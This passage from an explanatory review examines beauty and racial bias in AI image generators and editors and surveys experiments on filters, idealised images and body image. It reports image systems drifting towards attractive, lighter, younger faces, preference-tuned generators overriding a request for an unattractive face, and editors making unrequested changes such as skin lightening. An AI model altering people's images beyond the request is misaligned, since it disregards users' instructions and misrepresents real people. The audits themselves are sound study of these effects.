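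The researchers suspect that models trained on photographs miss whatever makes newer synthetic faces appealing, but they did not test this. The human ratings also have limits, since all the raters lived in the United States and most systems contributed only 20 to 60 rated pictures. Still, human ratings are the better measure here because the question is how attractive the faces are to people. A developer that tuned its generator until the SCUT gap disappeared could report the problem solved while users still saw faces much more attractive than ordinary ones.

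### Race, age and "ugly" prompts

Averaged across the image generators and three automated attractiveness scores, faces from prompts for White people scored highest, while Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces scored lowest. White faces ranked first on SCUT and Korean faces ranked first on MEBeauty, but the same three groups ranked lowest on all three scores.

The scoring models are biased to some extent. On SCUT's scale, photographs of White people score 0.23 higher than photographs of Black people, but among generated faces the difference is 0.61. The other two scores also show a wider gap for generated faces than for photographs, which a constant preference for White faces cannot explain. Adjusting for age, skin lightness, weight, make-up and the other facial attributes in the audit leaves 77% of the SCUT gap and 99% of the MEBeauty gap in place. Alvero and colleagues concede that bias could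 still be a factor, because a scoring model might respond more strongly to the same improvement on a White face than on a Black one. Given how the scores did against human raters, the order of the groups is better established than the size of the gaps.

Another audit, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used prompts that explicitly described people's looks. The researchers had GPT-4 list positive, negative and neutral adjectives for body parts, then used them to build 1,496 prompts for men, women and non-binary people. They gave these to two image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, either directly or after a language model had expanded them. Women and non-binary social media users rated 1,200 of the 5,984 images. In 86.5% of the rated images the person had lighter skin, and in 74% raters put the person in a younger age group. Prompts with supposedly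 ugly traits, such as a wide nose, more often produced sexualised pictures, even though Freepik trained F-Lite only on images it considered safe for work.

Without a comparison set, it is hard to say how far 86.5% is from what a neutral model would produce. The lists, and so the judgments of which features count as ugly, came from GPT-4 rather than a panel of people. The study does show that users who ask for a plain or unfashionable feature do not reliably get an image of an ordinary person who has it.

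### Why a generator might drift towards beauty

Developers often tune image generators on human preferences. They show people pairs or sets of pictures, ask which are better, train a model to predict the answers, and adjust the generator so that its pictures score highly with that model. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced how a preference for good-looking people could enter at each step.

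They first had 47 participants rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Of the two real faces in each set, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked to judge image quality, though less strongly than when asked for their aesthetic preference.

To test preference models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 faces and altered 40 attributes one at a time, from blond hair to a double chin. In four of the five models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did (between 0.49 and 0.68). They also prompted the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face". A classifier rated the results 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjustment to raise the score from a preference model, the same prompt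 produced results rated 0.87, so the tuning had overridden the user's request.

That classifier learned from celebrity labels, as SwinFace did, so the exact figures warrant the same caution. The experiments also used research set-ups, not the commercial products in the 27-system audit, and Alvero and colleagues could not separate the effects of tuning from those of training data or filtering. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is itself an aggregate effect. Nobody does anything wrong by preferring the prettier of two pictures, but a generator trained on enough of those preferences may stop producing plain faces, even when someone asks for one.

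### Unrequested changes by generative editors

Generative editors matter more for unrequested beautification because they start from a real person's photograph. Studies published in 2026 measured several kinds of changes that users did not ask for.

The clearest result concerns skin colour. Seo, Hong and colleagues (*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, 2026) had three AI image editors apply 20 instructions, such as presenting the person as a senior executive or as a cleaner, to each of 84 portraits balanced by race, sex and age. No instruction mentioned race or skin tone. Two AI models compared the 5,040 edited portraits with the originals and judged the skin to be lighter in 62% to 71% of the edits, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for White people.

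Human raters checked 500 of these pictures and also saw a difference between racial groups, but the average lightening they reported on the five-point scale was only a little over a third of what the AI judges reported. The automated measure exaggerated the change here, whereas the attractiveness scores understated the gap for several newer generators, so researchers have no simple correction for automated scores in general. Some of the lightening may also come from the lighting of the new scene, which a rater cannot easily separate from a change in the skin.

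Identity drift is the gradual loss of a person's likeness over successive edits. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) used six editors to apply four instructions in a row to photographs of celebrities, changing hair, hats, glasses or the direction of the head. This produced about a million images. They used face-recognition software to compare each result with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most of the editors, average similarity over the four edits was 22% to 33% lower than at the start. The editors also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, such as changing hair colour when told to change the cut. These changes were more common for men, especially dark-skinned men, and for older people.

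A face can become less similar to the original, though, without becoming prettier. Nair and colleagues counted changes to hair, accessories and pose, so their count would not have included smoother skin or a smaller nose.

*Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) is the most relevant audit. It tested five current commercial editing configurations, including versions of GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1, on previews of cosmetic surgery to tighten the jaw and neck or reshape the nose. The most common failure was generic beautification, with smoother skin, whiter teeth and slightly larger eyes. Every request therefore told the editor not to smooth skin, remove wrinkles or apply a beauty filter, but some results still had smoother skin on the forehead and around the eyes. The median colour change was 3.1 units in the upper face, which was supposed to stay the same, against 6.6 in the region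 the editor was asked to change. Pasting the original pixels back over everything outside that region reduced the 3.1 to 0.04. One editor, FLUX 3, returned most of the jaw-and-neck pictures almost unchanged, which an audit that checked only for unwanted changes could mistake for restraint.

The colour measure shows that the forehead and eyes changed, but not that they changed for the better, and Ilyosbekov did not count how often he saw beautification. He used only 15 faces, all synthetic. Someone who asks for a facelift preview, unlike someone who asks for a beach background, has already said that they want to look better, so the editors may have been extending the request.

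None of these studies measures how often an image editor makes a face prettier when asked to change something else, and the evidence on that question is still anecdotal. Measuring it would not be hard. A study could reuse Gulati and colleagues' design, replacing the filter with an ordinary edit, such as a new background, and using raters who do not know which version they are seeing.

### Pictures that nobody posted

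Researchers generated the 51,300 faces in the 27-system audit to score them, so the results may not reflect what people see online. The prompts called for equal numbers of Ethiopian pharmacists and German cooks, to make the systems easy to compare. Real users choose their own prompts, often ask for several versions and share the one they like best, so the faces that reach a feed could be prettier than the audit's average. They could also be rarer than feared if most people use these tools for birthday cards and cartoons.

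A higher attractiveness score also does not imply a bigger effect on the person looking. If Mia Lerner is right that she can dismiss an obviously artificial beauty but not a friend with slightly smoother skin, an editor that changes each face a little could do more harm than a generator that turns out fashion models, even though the generator would score higher in an audit. Scoring faces could not show whether they change how people judge others, so Alvero and colleagues ran a separate hiring experiment to test that. Researchers likewise have to give people a filter to learn whether it changes how they feel about their own faces.

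## Experiments in which people alter their own face

To measure how a filter affects its user, researchers randomly assign people to use it or do another task, then ask both groups how they feel about their looks. If the comparison group reads an article, any difference between the groups includes the effect of staring at one's own face for five minutes. Having the comparison group look at themselves through an ordinary camera isolates the filter's effect.

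### Editing a selfie

Mills, Musto and colleagues (2018), in *"Selfie" harm*, recruited 110 female students in Toronto for what they described as a study of personality and social media. One group took a single headshot and posted it to their own Facebook or Instagram profile. Another could take several and retouch them with an app before posting. The control group read an article about travel. Before and after the task, about ten minutes apart, each woman marked on six lines how she felt at that moment. Three of the six measures changed differently between the groups:

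| Average change (0 to 100 scale) | Untouched selfie | Retouched selfie | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically attractive | -6.5 | -6.0 | +1.9 |
| Confident | -15.9 | -7.4 | -5.1 |
| Anxious | +10.0 | +5.5 | -4.9 |

The retouching group's ratings of their own attractiveness fell by 7.9 points relative to the readers' ratings. That is 0.54 standard deviations of the change scores, or 0.38 standard deviations of the women's ratings before the task. But the women who posted an untouched selfie lost about as much. Only the comparison between the two selfie groups isolates the effect of retouching, and they differed by half a point. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 7 points worse with retouching to 8 points better, so retouching could have roughly doubled the loss or eliminated it.

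Retouching may even have helped confidence, which fell 8.5 points less among the women who retouched than among those who could not. If retouching had no effect, a gap like this would occur by chance about six times in a hundred. Mills and colleagues therefore have fair evidence that posting a selfie for friends to see makes young women feel worse for a few minutes, but almost none about the effect of editing.

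Tiggemann, Anderberg and Brown (2020), in *Uploading your best self*, had 130 women aged 18 to 30 edit a selfie after showing half of them Instagram pictures of thin women and the other half pictures of average-sized women. The thin pictures made women less satisfied with their faces and bodies, but did not lead them to edit more. According to Flinders University's *Editing selfies is counter productive* (2020), the women spent about four and a half minutes on edits such as smoothing skin, removing dark circles and reshaping the face. After editing, both groups were in a worse mood and more dissatisfied with their faces than before.

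These women were randomly assigned the pictures they saw, but not whether they edited. Dissatisfaction rose most among those who edited most. Editing may have made them dislike their faces, or women who disliked how they looked may have edited more. Since nobody took a selfie without editing it, taking the picture could account for the whole rise, as it could in the Toronto experiment.

### Looking through a live filter

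Live filters alter a face without manual editing. In an early experiment, reported in *Mirror, Mirror on My Phone*, Fribourg and colleagues (2021) had people look at themselves through filters that moved or resized the eyes, reshaped the face, tilted the eyebrows or added virtual glasses. They rated the personality, emotion, appeal and intelligence that each altered face conveyed, and found the image less believable when the filter deformed their features. These ratings were of the face on the screen, so they do not show whether anyone felt differently about their real face.

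Niu (2021), in *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive*, did ask how people felt about their own looks, and found a benefit. Niu randomly assigned 150 female first-year students at a Chinese university to see themselves on an iPad through either the ordinary front camera or a beauty filter that cleared the skin, slimmed the face, enlarged the eyes and narrowed the nose. The students thought they were testing camera apps for resolution and colour. They saw their faces during a staged equipment check and for another 15 seconds afterwards, then answered questions about their looks and mood.

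Those who saw the filtered face rated their looks 0.56 standard deviations higher and their positive mood 0.41 higher. The gain in self-rated looks is probably overstated, because the filter group happened to have higher general self-esteem a week before the experiment. It fell to about a third of a standard deviation after Niu adjusted for that and for earlier satisfaction with their looks. The mood gain stayed at about 0.4 after a similar adjustment. Students who noticed a lot of enhancement benefited more, although Niu had expected them to benefit less because the improved face would seem out of reach.

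Scores on a reaction-time test, which measures how readily people link themselves with pleasant words, did not show the same gain. They fell in both groups, and by more in the filter group. But the filter group started higher, so some of its larger fall may be a return to its usual level.

For a master's thesis at Leiden University, *The effects of real-time Augmented Reality Filters on self-esteem*, Theuvenet (2026) built two live filters, one that flattered the face and one that widened it and added dark circles. Eleven women each recorded a video with one of the filters, believing that the next participant would watch it. Self-esteem also fell in both of these groups, and they did not differ significantly. But with six women in one group and five in the other, the study had a good chance of detecting only an effect of nearly two standard deviations or more. It also had no group without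 a filter, so the decline could have come from the filters, the camera or the imagined audience.

Theuvenet also cites a 2024 study by Dijkslag and colleagues in which body satisfaction fell after people saw beautifying filters, while distorting filters had no significant effect. That seems to contradict Niu, but the two studies measured different things. Niu dropped the questions about weight and body shape and kept those about appearance in general.

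### Seeing a slimmer version of oneself

Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz ran the best-known experiment on self-comparison, published online in 2024. Their final sample was 187 US adults, mostly White women, with an average age of 36. They randomly assigned 63 people to apply a face-slimming filter to themselves, 79 to watch someone else use it, and 45 to apply a filter that only tinted their own image blue. The blue-tint group is a better control than Mills's readers because its members also looked at themselves.

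The people who slimmed their own faces reported the most comparison. *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they also saw a wider gap between their current and ideal bodies, had a stronger desire to lose weight and preferred their filtered image to their real appearance. They judged themselves more by their looks and held stronger anti-fat attitudes. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) puts the increase in anti-fat attitudes at 11%, which is hard to interpret because a questionnaire score has no natural zero. Schroeder called the filter "relatively subtle", so stronger ones might have larger effects.

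The results call for caution because the groups may differ in more than the treatment. The researchers excluded people who used a filter other than the assigned one, and exclusions after random assignment can have this effect. If they aimed for equal groups, chance would produce a split as uneven as 63, 79 and 45 only about once in a hundred times. The evidence is also weak for the claim that comparing oneself with one's own filtered face is more powerful than comparing oneself with a stranger's, because the two scores come from differently worded questions. According to *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, the researchers asked people who saw themselves about self-comparison and people who watched the video about comparison with someone else.

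### How the harm might arise

Researchers who expect harm usually describe the same three steps. The user accepts the altered face as her own, then measures herself against it, and when she removes the filter, she feels the difference between that face and her real one. The experimental evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

People seem willing to accept a better-looking face as their own. Niu describes a 2008 experiment by Epley and Whitchurch, who showed people their own photograph among versions morphed to look more or less attractive. On average, participants were more likely to pick an enhanced version as the original. Fribourg and colleagues found that people trust the image less once a filter visibly deforms the face, which suggests a limit. Accepting an altered face also need not change how people think of themselves. *Fluid face but not gender* reports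 that live filters making faces more masculine or feminine had no effect on participants' gender identity.

The next step, in which the altered face becomes the standard, has mixed support. *Augmented self* (Javornik, Marder and colleagues, 2021) reports three laboratory experiments comparing an ordinary mirror with a screen that showed users their live face wearing virtual make-up. Participants rated how attractive they felt and how attractive they would like to be. In the first experiment, the gap between the two ratings widened among people who already liked their looks, mainly because they rated their actual attractiveness lower. In the second, it narrowed among people who did not, because they lowered their ideal. Neither change came mainly from a higher ideal, the effect usually attributed to filters.

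These results also make any average hard to interpret, because a filter could hurt some users, help others and have no effect overall. Javornik and colleagues, summarizing their work in *How AR Filters Impact People's Self-Image* (2021), warn businesses that harm varies widely between customers. Niu found no similar differences by self-esteem or earlier satisfaction with appearance, but 75 people per group, though enough to detect a moderate average effect, is far too few to detect a modest difference between types of people.

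Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz measured the comparison itself and used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the filter's effect passed through it. The filter made people compare more, and those who compared more also had a stronger desire to lose weight. Random assignment supports only the first of these links, because someone already unhappy with her weight might both compare more and want to lose weight, whichever filter she got. Comparison helped to account for the desire to lose weight, for self-objectification (judging oneself mainly by appearance) and for anti-fat attitudes. But it did not account for the wider gap between actual and ideal body, which it should explain best according to the theory.

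Body dysmorphic thoughts accounted for more of the outcomes. The researchers measured them with statements such as one about being much happier if one could look the way one wished, but agreeing with that is so close to wanting a different body that it hardly explains the wish. Schroeder told Dolan that slimming filters can trigger body dysmorphia. A questionnaire given after a few minutes with a filter can detect a troubled thought, but not the lasting preoccupation that clinicians diagnose as body dysmorphic disorder.

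None of these experiments isolated the last step, in which the user sees her unfiltered face again. A researcher could test it by giving everyone the same filter, then showing a random half their unfiltered faces through the same camera and asking everyone how they feel. If the usual account is right, only the people who saw their unfiltered faces should feel worse. Niu's procedure did not include a return to the plain camera, which may be why the students felt better.

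The Flinders experiment comes closest to showing that the gap between the edited face and the real one is what hurts. Tiggemann told Medical Xpress (2020) that women were much happier with the edited selfie than with the original, yet ended up more dissatisfied with their faces. Mills and colleagues offer another explanation, that scrutinising a photo in order to fix it makes people think about their flaws. If they are right, a one-tap filter should be fairly harmless, because the user never looks for anything to correct. If the gap is what hurts, a one-tap filter is no safer than ten minutes of editing, and a filter that is on by default could be more harmful, because the user may not realise why she looks better on screen than in the mirror.

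Live filters might also have a stronger effect than still pictures. *Beauty Filters in Self-Perception* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds, without a test, that users are looking into a distorted mirror. In *How Augmented Reality Beauty Filters Can Affect Self-Perception*, Clara Isakowitsch of University College Dublin reports that most of the eight people she interviewed felt more affected by moving with a filter than by looking at an enhanced selfie. She left the comparison as a hypothesis for later studies.

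### Benefits to the user

Niu's result is the clearest measured benefit, and assimilation is a reasonable explanation for it. Psychologists use this term for when people respond to someone better off by feeling closer to them, instead of feeling worse by contrast. A filtered face should encourage assimilation because it is recognisably the user's own, and she may think she could look like that with a little effort. Niu chose the filter that five students in a pilot had liked best, partly because it looked natural. Users also tend to pick filters they like, so the choice is realistic, but the benefit might not carry over to a filter that someone else applied by default.

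Other benefits come from software that does not beautify. In a 2025 experiment by Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry, which the review of AI self-images includes, 32 students and recent graduates played games in groups of four over video, once with their own faces and once as cartoon avatars. Their self-esteem was 1.05 standard deviations higher when they appeared as avatars. This is a very large effect, but the avatars ran on FaceTime and the ordinary video on Zoom, so the app changed along with the face. The gain may also come from relief at not being on camera, which a filter that narrows the nose would not provide.

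For people with a visible difference, such as a scar, a birthmark or a drooping face after a stroke, a filter might make a picture look ordinary rather than ideal. Caroline Rocha has described filters as a lifeline, which suggests that this can matter a great deal. None of these experiments recruited people with visible differences as a group, so they provide no estimate of the benefit.

Researchers have also looked for benefits less often than for harm. None of the eight studies in the same review measured positive body image, which means appreciating and accepting one's body, beyond merely not disliking it. Dietel and Vocks (2026), published after the review's search ended, measured body appreciation, but not as an outcome of seeing the filters.

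### What these designs leave open

These experiments measured effects only over minutes. Mills's participants gave their second ratings about ten minutes after the first, and Niu's saw the filter for well under ten minutes. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a drop or a rise lasts. They are also far too small to detect a lasting loss of 0.002 standard deviations per use, as in the earlier example. Detecting even an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group.

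The participants were mostly women, and almost all were adults. Mills and colleagues accepted 16-year-olds, but their average participant was 19. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about boys, or about girls as young as the 10- and 11-year-olds Pescott interviewed. They also covered few countries, most of them wealthy. The main exception is Niu's sample, in which 68% of the students came from rural China, and it also showed the clearest benefit. Niu suggests that Chinese students may be used to enhanced faces, since many selfie apps there apply a filter by default. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's participants, by contrast, were old enough that many had grown up without filters. Familiarity might explain the different results, but so might the different filters, questions and control groups.

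Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. Someone who has just slimmed her face on a screen and then answers questions about losing weight and about fat people could easily guess the study's purpose. Mills and colleagues asked their participants afterwards what they thought the study was about and found no sign of this problem, although the consent form had warned them that they might have to post a selfie. Niu used the most elaborate cover story, and none of the students later reported any suspicion, but 93% of those in the filter group could tell that the camera was in beauty mode.

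The experiments also leave out much of what happens in ordinary use. None of them tested a generative editor, so they cannot show how people react to unrequested beautification. Apart from the women who posted selfies in Toronto, participants mostly looked at themselves because the researchers asked them to, not to impress anyone they knew. For a girl whose friends all filter their pictures, much of the benefit may be not being the only one who doesn't, and testing a student alone in a cubicle with an iPad cannot measure that benefit.

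## Experiments in which people see idealised images of others

Friends who see a filtered selfie did not consent to the filter. To measure how such pictures affect viewers, researchers show people idealised images, meaning pictures of unusually attractive, thin or fit people, whether selected, retouched or generated. The control group sees something else, so any harm to viewers can show up as a difference between the groups, unlike in the earlier example of a trial on 1% of users.

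### The standard design

Participants, usually female students, rate their bodies before and after looking at pictures. The researcher randomly assigns some of them to idealised images and the rest to neutral ones, such as landscapes. *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?* describes a typical set of pictures: 15 photographs of young women in bikinis, underwear or sportswear, each shown for ten seconds. To strengthen the effect, the researchers also asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "This woman is thinner than me". This design shows what happens when people compare themselves with a picture, but not how often they would do so while scrolling.

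A landscape is also an imperfect control for a bikini photograph because it shows no person at all. *Your fitness-sharing is a reminder for my poor body* made a closer comparison, between two kinds of fitness post. Posts that showed bodies lowered women's body esteem relative to travel pictures, while posts that showed only running performance made no significant difference. This suggests that the effect came from the appearance of the bodies rather than from the reminder that someone else had been exercising.

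Participants may also guess the purpose of an experiment and answer accordingly. Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez (2025), in *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use*, tried to prevent this among 327 Spanish students by advertising a study about food and photographs of women, mixing in pictures of food, and asking about hunger before asking about the body. Each student saw thin, fit and plus-size women as well as neutral pictures, in varying order, so her responses could be compared with one another. Body satisfaction fell after the thin and fit women and rose after the plus-size ones. Both effects were stronger among students who often compared themselves with influencers, but time and activity on Instagram made no difference. However, the students described their comparison habits after seeing the pictures, which may have influenced their answers.

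The rise after plus-size pictures matters for filters. If ordinary faces reassure viewers in the same way, a girl's unfiltered selfie slightly reassures her friends. If she switched to a filter, they would lose that reassurance and see one more idealised face.

### From magazine models to friends

The first of these experiments used magazine pictures of fashion models, who were strangers to the viewer and clearly unusual. Social media added pictures of people more like the viewer. Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez describe a 2016 experiment by Brown and Tiggemann in which Instagram pictures of celebrities and of attractive peers both made women more dissatisfied with their bodies. The effect was larger in women who compared themselves more with the pictures.

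Engeln, Loach and colleagues (2020), in *Compared to Facebook, Instagram use causes more appearance comparison*, had participants use the platforms themselves instead of viewing chosen pictures. They gave 308 female students an iPad for seven minutes and randomly assigned them to use Instagram, use Facebook or play a matching game. The Instagram group ended up less satisfied with their bodies and in a worse mood. The Facebook group did not, although they also reported comparing their looks with other people's more than the game players did, so comparison alone did not reliably lower satisfaction. The Instagram group recalled spending more time on pictures and videos of people, which may be why they compared most.

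Browsing Instagram for seven minutes is closer to everyday life than watching a slideshow, but we cannot tell from the result what caused the harm. Participants see advertisements, friends, celebrities and recommended posts, some edited and some not. Removing every filter from the platform might have changed the result a lot or not at all.

Kleemans and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of editing in *Picture Perfect* by showing 144 girls aged 14 to 18 the same Instagram selfies, either in their original form or retouched and reshaped. Girls who saw the edited selfies reported a lower body image, especially if they tended to compare themselves with others. They also rated the edited selfies more positively than the other group rated the originals. They noticed the filters and effects but mostly missed that the bodies had been reshaped, and girls in both groups found the pictures realistic.

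Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of the fifteen-year-old with two hundred friends. The viewers were the right age, and the pictures were selfies that differed only in their editing. But the selfies showed strangers, and the edits changed bodies as well as skin, so the result may overstate the effect of lightly smoothing a friend's face.

Engaging on social media with an attractive person one already knows can have quite a small effect on body image. In *The effects of active social media engagement with peers on body image*, 56 young women engaged with a peer they considered attractive, and 62 with a family member. Body image worsened by 0.13 standard deviations in the first group and by 0.02 in the second. The 0.13 change is less than half the size of the worked example of *d* given earlier. Each woman already knew the person she engaged with, so that person's looks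 were presumably no surprise.

Most, but not all, of this evidence comes from young women. In *Self-Esteem, But Not Age, Moderates the Influence of Viewing Social Media*, Price, Pink and colleagues showed images of thin or average-sized women to 690 adult women and found that the effect depended on a viewer's self-esteem but not on her age. PsyPost's *Fitspiration images harm body image* describes an experiment by Rachel Rodgers and colleagues with 509 women and 489 men aged 18 to 25. Pictures meant to inspire exercise ("fitspiration") harmed body image, while content that celebrated varied bodies benefited both sexes.

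Some experiments find no effect. In *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery*, three groups of about 100 women each saw a different set of social media pictures. Average body satisfaction rose by between 0.5 and 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with no significant difference between groups. All three groups also reported the same amount of comparison, 3.8 on average. This may explain the result, since the theory gives no reason to expect different effects from pictures that provoke equal comparison.

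### Human and AI-generated influencers

Companies now run Instagram accounts for "virtual influencers", computer-generated characters who post about clothes and holidays as human influencers do. *Psychology experiment compares how real and computer-generated influencers affect women across adulthood* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment on them, in which the researchers published their hypotheses and plans before collecting data. Hangrui Tian, Jennifer Harriger and colleagues at Pepperdine University recruited 303 US women aged 18 to 74. They collected pictures of AI-generated influencers and paired each with a little-known human influencer of similar demographics, colouring, pose and amount of visible skin. Student raters helped them pick the 20 AI-generated pictures that best fitted criteria such as conventional beauty and looking human. One group of women saw these pictures,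 another saw the matching humans, and a control group saw houses and rooms. The researchers did not tell participants that any influencer was artificial.

Seeing either kind of influencer left women modestly more dissatisfied with their bodies than seeing the houses did. Older and younger women responded alike to the two kinds. Neither kind appeared to change women's satisfaction with their faces or their interest in cosmetic surgery.

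The Pepperdine result for faces complicates concerns about appearance filters, which mostly alter the face. It conflicts with the selfie-editing experiment by Tiggemann and colleagues, in which thin Instagram models made women less satisfied with their faces as well as their bodies. The two studies used different comparison groups, average-sized women in one and buildings in the other, and the Pepperdine pictures included bikinis and workout gear, which may have drawn attention away from faces. Neither experiment was designed around faces, so settling the disagreement would take a study that was.

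Earlier experiments had also disagreed about artificial influencers. In one 2023 study, human and virtual influencers both made viewers more anxious about their looks, but the human ones had a larger effect. That study used one influencer per group and told participants which one was computer-generated. Another 2023 study found virtual influencers at least as harmful to followers' well-being as human ones. Perhaps people are hurt less by comparing themselves with a face they know is artificial, as Mia Lerner's account of her own reactions would suggest. But the studies also used different pictures and measured different things, and only an experiment that told a randomly chosen half of the viewers the truth could separate these explanations.

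### Judging ordinary faces after attractive ones

Idealised images may also change how viewers judge other people. In 1980, Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres reported that male students watching *Charlie's Angels*, a television series with three glamorous leads, rated a photograph of a potential blind date as less attractive than other male students did. The men had chosen what to watch, so the programme's fans might have been harder to please anyway, but Kenrick and Gutierres also found the effect in the laboratory. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which an ordinary face looks plainer after a beautiful one.

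The arrangement of the faces matters, though. In *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces*, an average face was rated more attractive when it was shown between two attractive ones. Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman (1987), in *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness*, found contrast when faces followed one another and assimilation when they were shown side by side, so that each was judged more like its neighbour. A feed that shows one picture at a time should therefore make the unfiltered girl look less attractive, while a group photo with filtered friends might make her look more attractive.

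Contrast also affects choices with consequences, such as whom to date. Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, analysed decisions at speed-dating events. The more attractive the previous partner, the less likely people were to want a date with the next one, and the effect was largest when the next one was moderately attractive. Only recent partners had this effect, which appeared almost entirely in men's decisions and weakened as people gained experience. A bias that fades within a few meetings would do little harm after a single picture, but on a phone the next picture arrives within seconds and could renew it.

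### A hiring experiment with AI-generated faces

Alvero and colleagues tested whether AI-generated faces have this effect on judgements of real people, in a preregistered hiring experiment that accompanied their audit of image generators. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first assessed the same four candidates, so that the researchers could adjust for how strict each participant was, and then assessed 20 more. Depending on their randomly assigned group, participants saw eight of these 20 with real faces, retouched versions of the same faces, or AI-generated faces. The other twelve, mixed in among the eight, were real people and the same for everyone. The written qualifications did not vary between groups.

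The measure of interest is how participants treated those twelve:

| Judgement of the twelve identical candidates | After real faces | After retouched faces | After AI-generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| Hireability (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

Participants who had seen AI-generated faces advanced an average of about 0.6 fewer real candidates out of twelve than those who had seen real faces. All three differences between the groups were statistically significant, but the evidence for two of them is not strong. For interviews, the data are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about ten percentage points.

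The AI faces advanced slightly more often than the real faces they replaced (84.8% of the time against 82.5%), a difference that chance could explain. Together the two shifts widened the gap between the eight and the twelve from 5 percentage points to 12. Participants could advance as many candidates as they liked, but the gap would matter to an employer who had a fixed number of interviews and had to choose between candidates.

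The result calls for caution mainly because the researchers picked the eight AI faces for their high attractiveness. Earlier raters had given them an average of 5.75 out of 7, against 2.99 for the real faces. Even the generator with the most attractive output in the audit averaged only 5.16, so ordinary AI pictures would probably have a weaker effect. The sets also differed in ethnicity. The AI faces included two Indian and two Brazilian people, while the real ones included two White and two East Asian people. Ethnicity, lighting or the polish of a synthetic image could explain part of the result.

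The pattern over time does not help to identify the cause. If each beautiful face made the next ordinary one look worse, as at the speed-dating events, candidates who came straight after an AI face should have lost the most. They did not, nor did the loss grow significantly with the number of AI faces a participant had already seen. The study may have been too small to detect such patterns. It also covered only one job and one sitting, so it provides no evidence about whether a recruiter would still be harsher the next day.

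Retouching had no detectable effect, but this is weak reassurance about filters. Alvero and colleagues copied the "One-tap Enhance" button in Facetune, a popular editing app, by smoothing and brightening the skin without changing the shape of the face or the size of the eyes. This raised the average automated attractiveness score by only 0.127 on a five-point scale, and no people rated the retouched faces. By contrast, the filter that Gulati and colleagues tested raised human ratings by one point out of seven. The data from the retouching experiment are also compatible with a drop of three or four percentage points in interviews after participants saw retouched faces. Alvero and colleagues could test the effect of a stronger filter by adding a fourth group that sees the same eight real people through one.

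The results also conflict with Lerner's hunch that subtle edits do more harm than obvious fakes. In a separate task, people identified the same eight AI faces as artificial 79% of the time, yet those faces lowered the ratings of real candidates. But her claim was about how she sees herself, and the hiring experiment did not ask participants about their own looks.

### How altered faces come to look normal

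Perceptual adaptation changes what looks normal, whereas contrast changes how attractive a face seems next to others. After watching a waterfall for a minute, people see the rocks beside it drift upwards, because their visual system has adjusted to the downward motion. Faces can produce a similar effect. In *Fitting the Mind to the World*, Rhodes, Jeffery and colleagues (2003) briefly showed people faces that all had the same distortion. Afterwards, the faces that looked most normal and most attractive to them had both shifted towards the distortion. The shift persisted when the test faces were tilted to a different angle from the earlier ones, so it was not just an after-image on the eye.

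Adaptation to filtered pictures would supply the missing step in the earlier example of the noses, because people could come to judge real noses by those pictures without noticing. It would also make homogenisation matter more, because a filter that moves millions of faces towards one template distorts them consistently, as the experiment did. If every circle of friends used a different filter, the changes would partly cancel out and people's sense of a normal face might hardly change.

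Adaptation can also help viewers. If the filtered look becomes ordinary, it should stop seeming like an achievement, and viewers may be less impressed by it.

But the laboratory effect follows brief exposure to strong, uniform distortions, and it could wear off quickly. A teenager sees filtered faces for a few hours and real ones at home and at school for the rest of the day, which should shift her sense of normal back. Coffey's interviewees said that the baseline had risen, though they may have been describing what their friends expect of a picture rather than what looks natural to them. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking heavy and light users of filters to adjust a photo of a face until it looks normal, then repeating the test after some of them had spent a month without filtered pictures.

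### Labels and disclaimers

The evidence on simple labels mostly supports Pescott's doubt that labelling edited pictures would help viewers. Labels should help if viewers are hurt because they mistake edited pictures for real ones, but Dolan cites a 2022 review which concluded that a notice saying an image has been retouched does not reliably protect women's body satisfaction.

A plain notice that a picture has been altered leaves the attractive picture in front of the viewer. It does not tell her which parts are false, and she usually does not know what to discount. She may also compare herself with the picture before she reads the notice. In *Perceptions of A.I.-Enhanced Bodies*, Flores Bravo and Ramenzoni showed 24 young adults pictures of bodies that were unaltered, altered by an AI tool or edited with ordinary apps. Participants recognised 83% to 99% of the AI-altered pictures, which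 had exaggerated features, but did much worse on the app-edited ones. Women got only 41% of the app-edited female bodies right. That figure is hard to interpret, because the task asked whether a picture was AI-enhanced and a person had edited these by hand. Still, it fits with Kleemans's study, in which girls noticed filters but missed reshaping.

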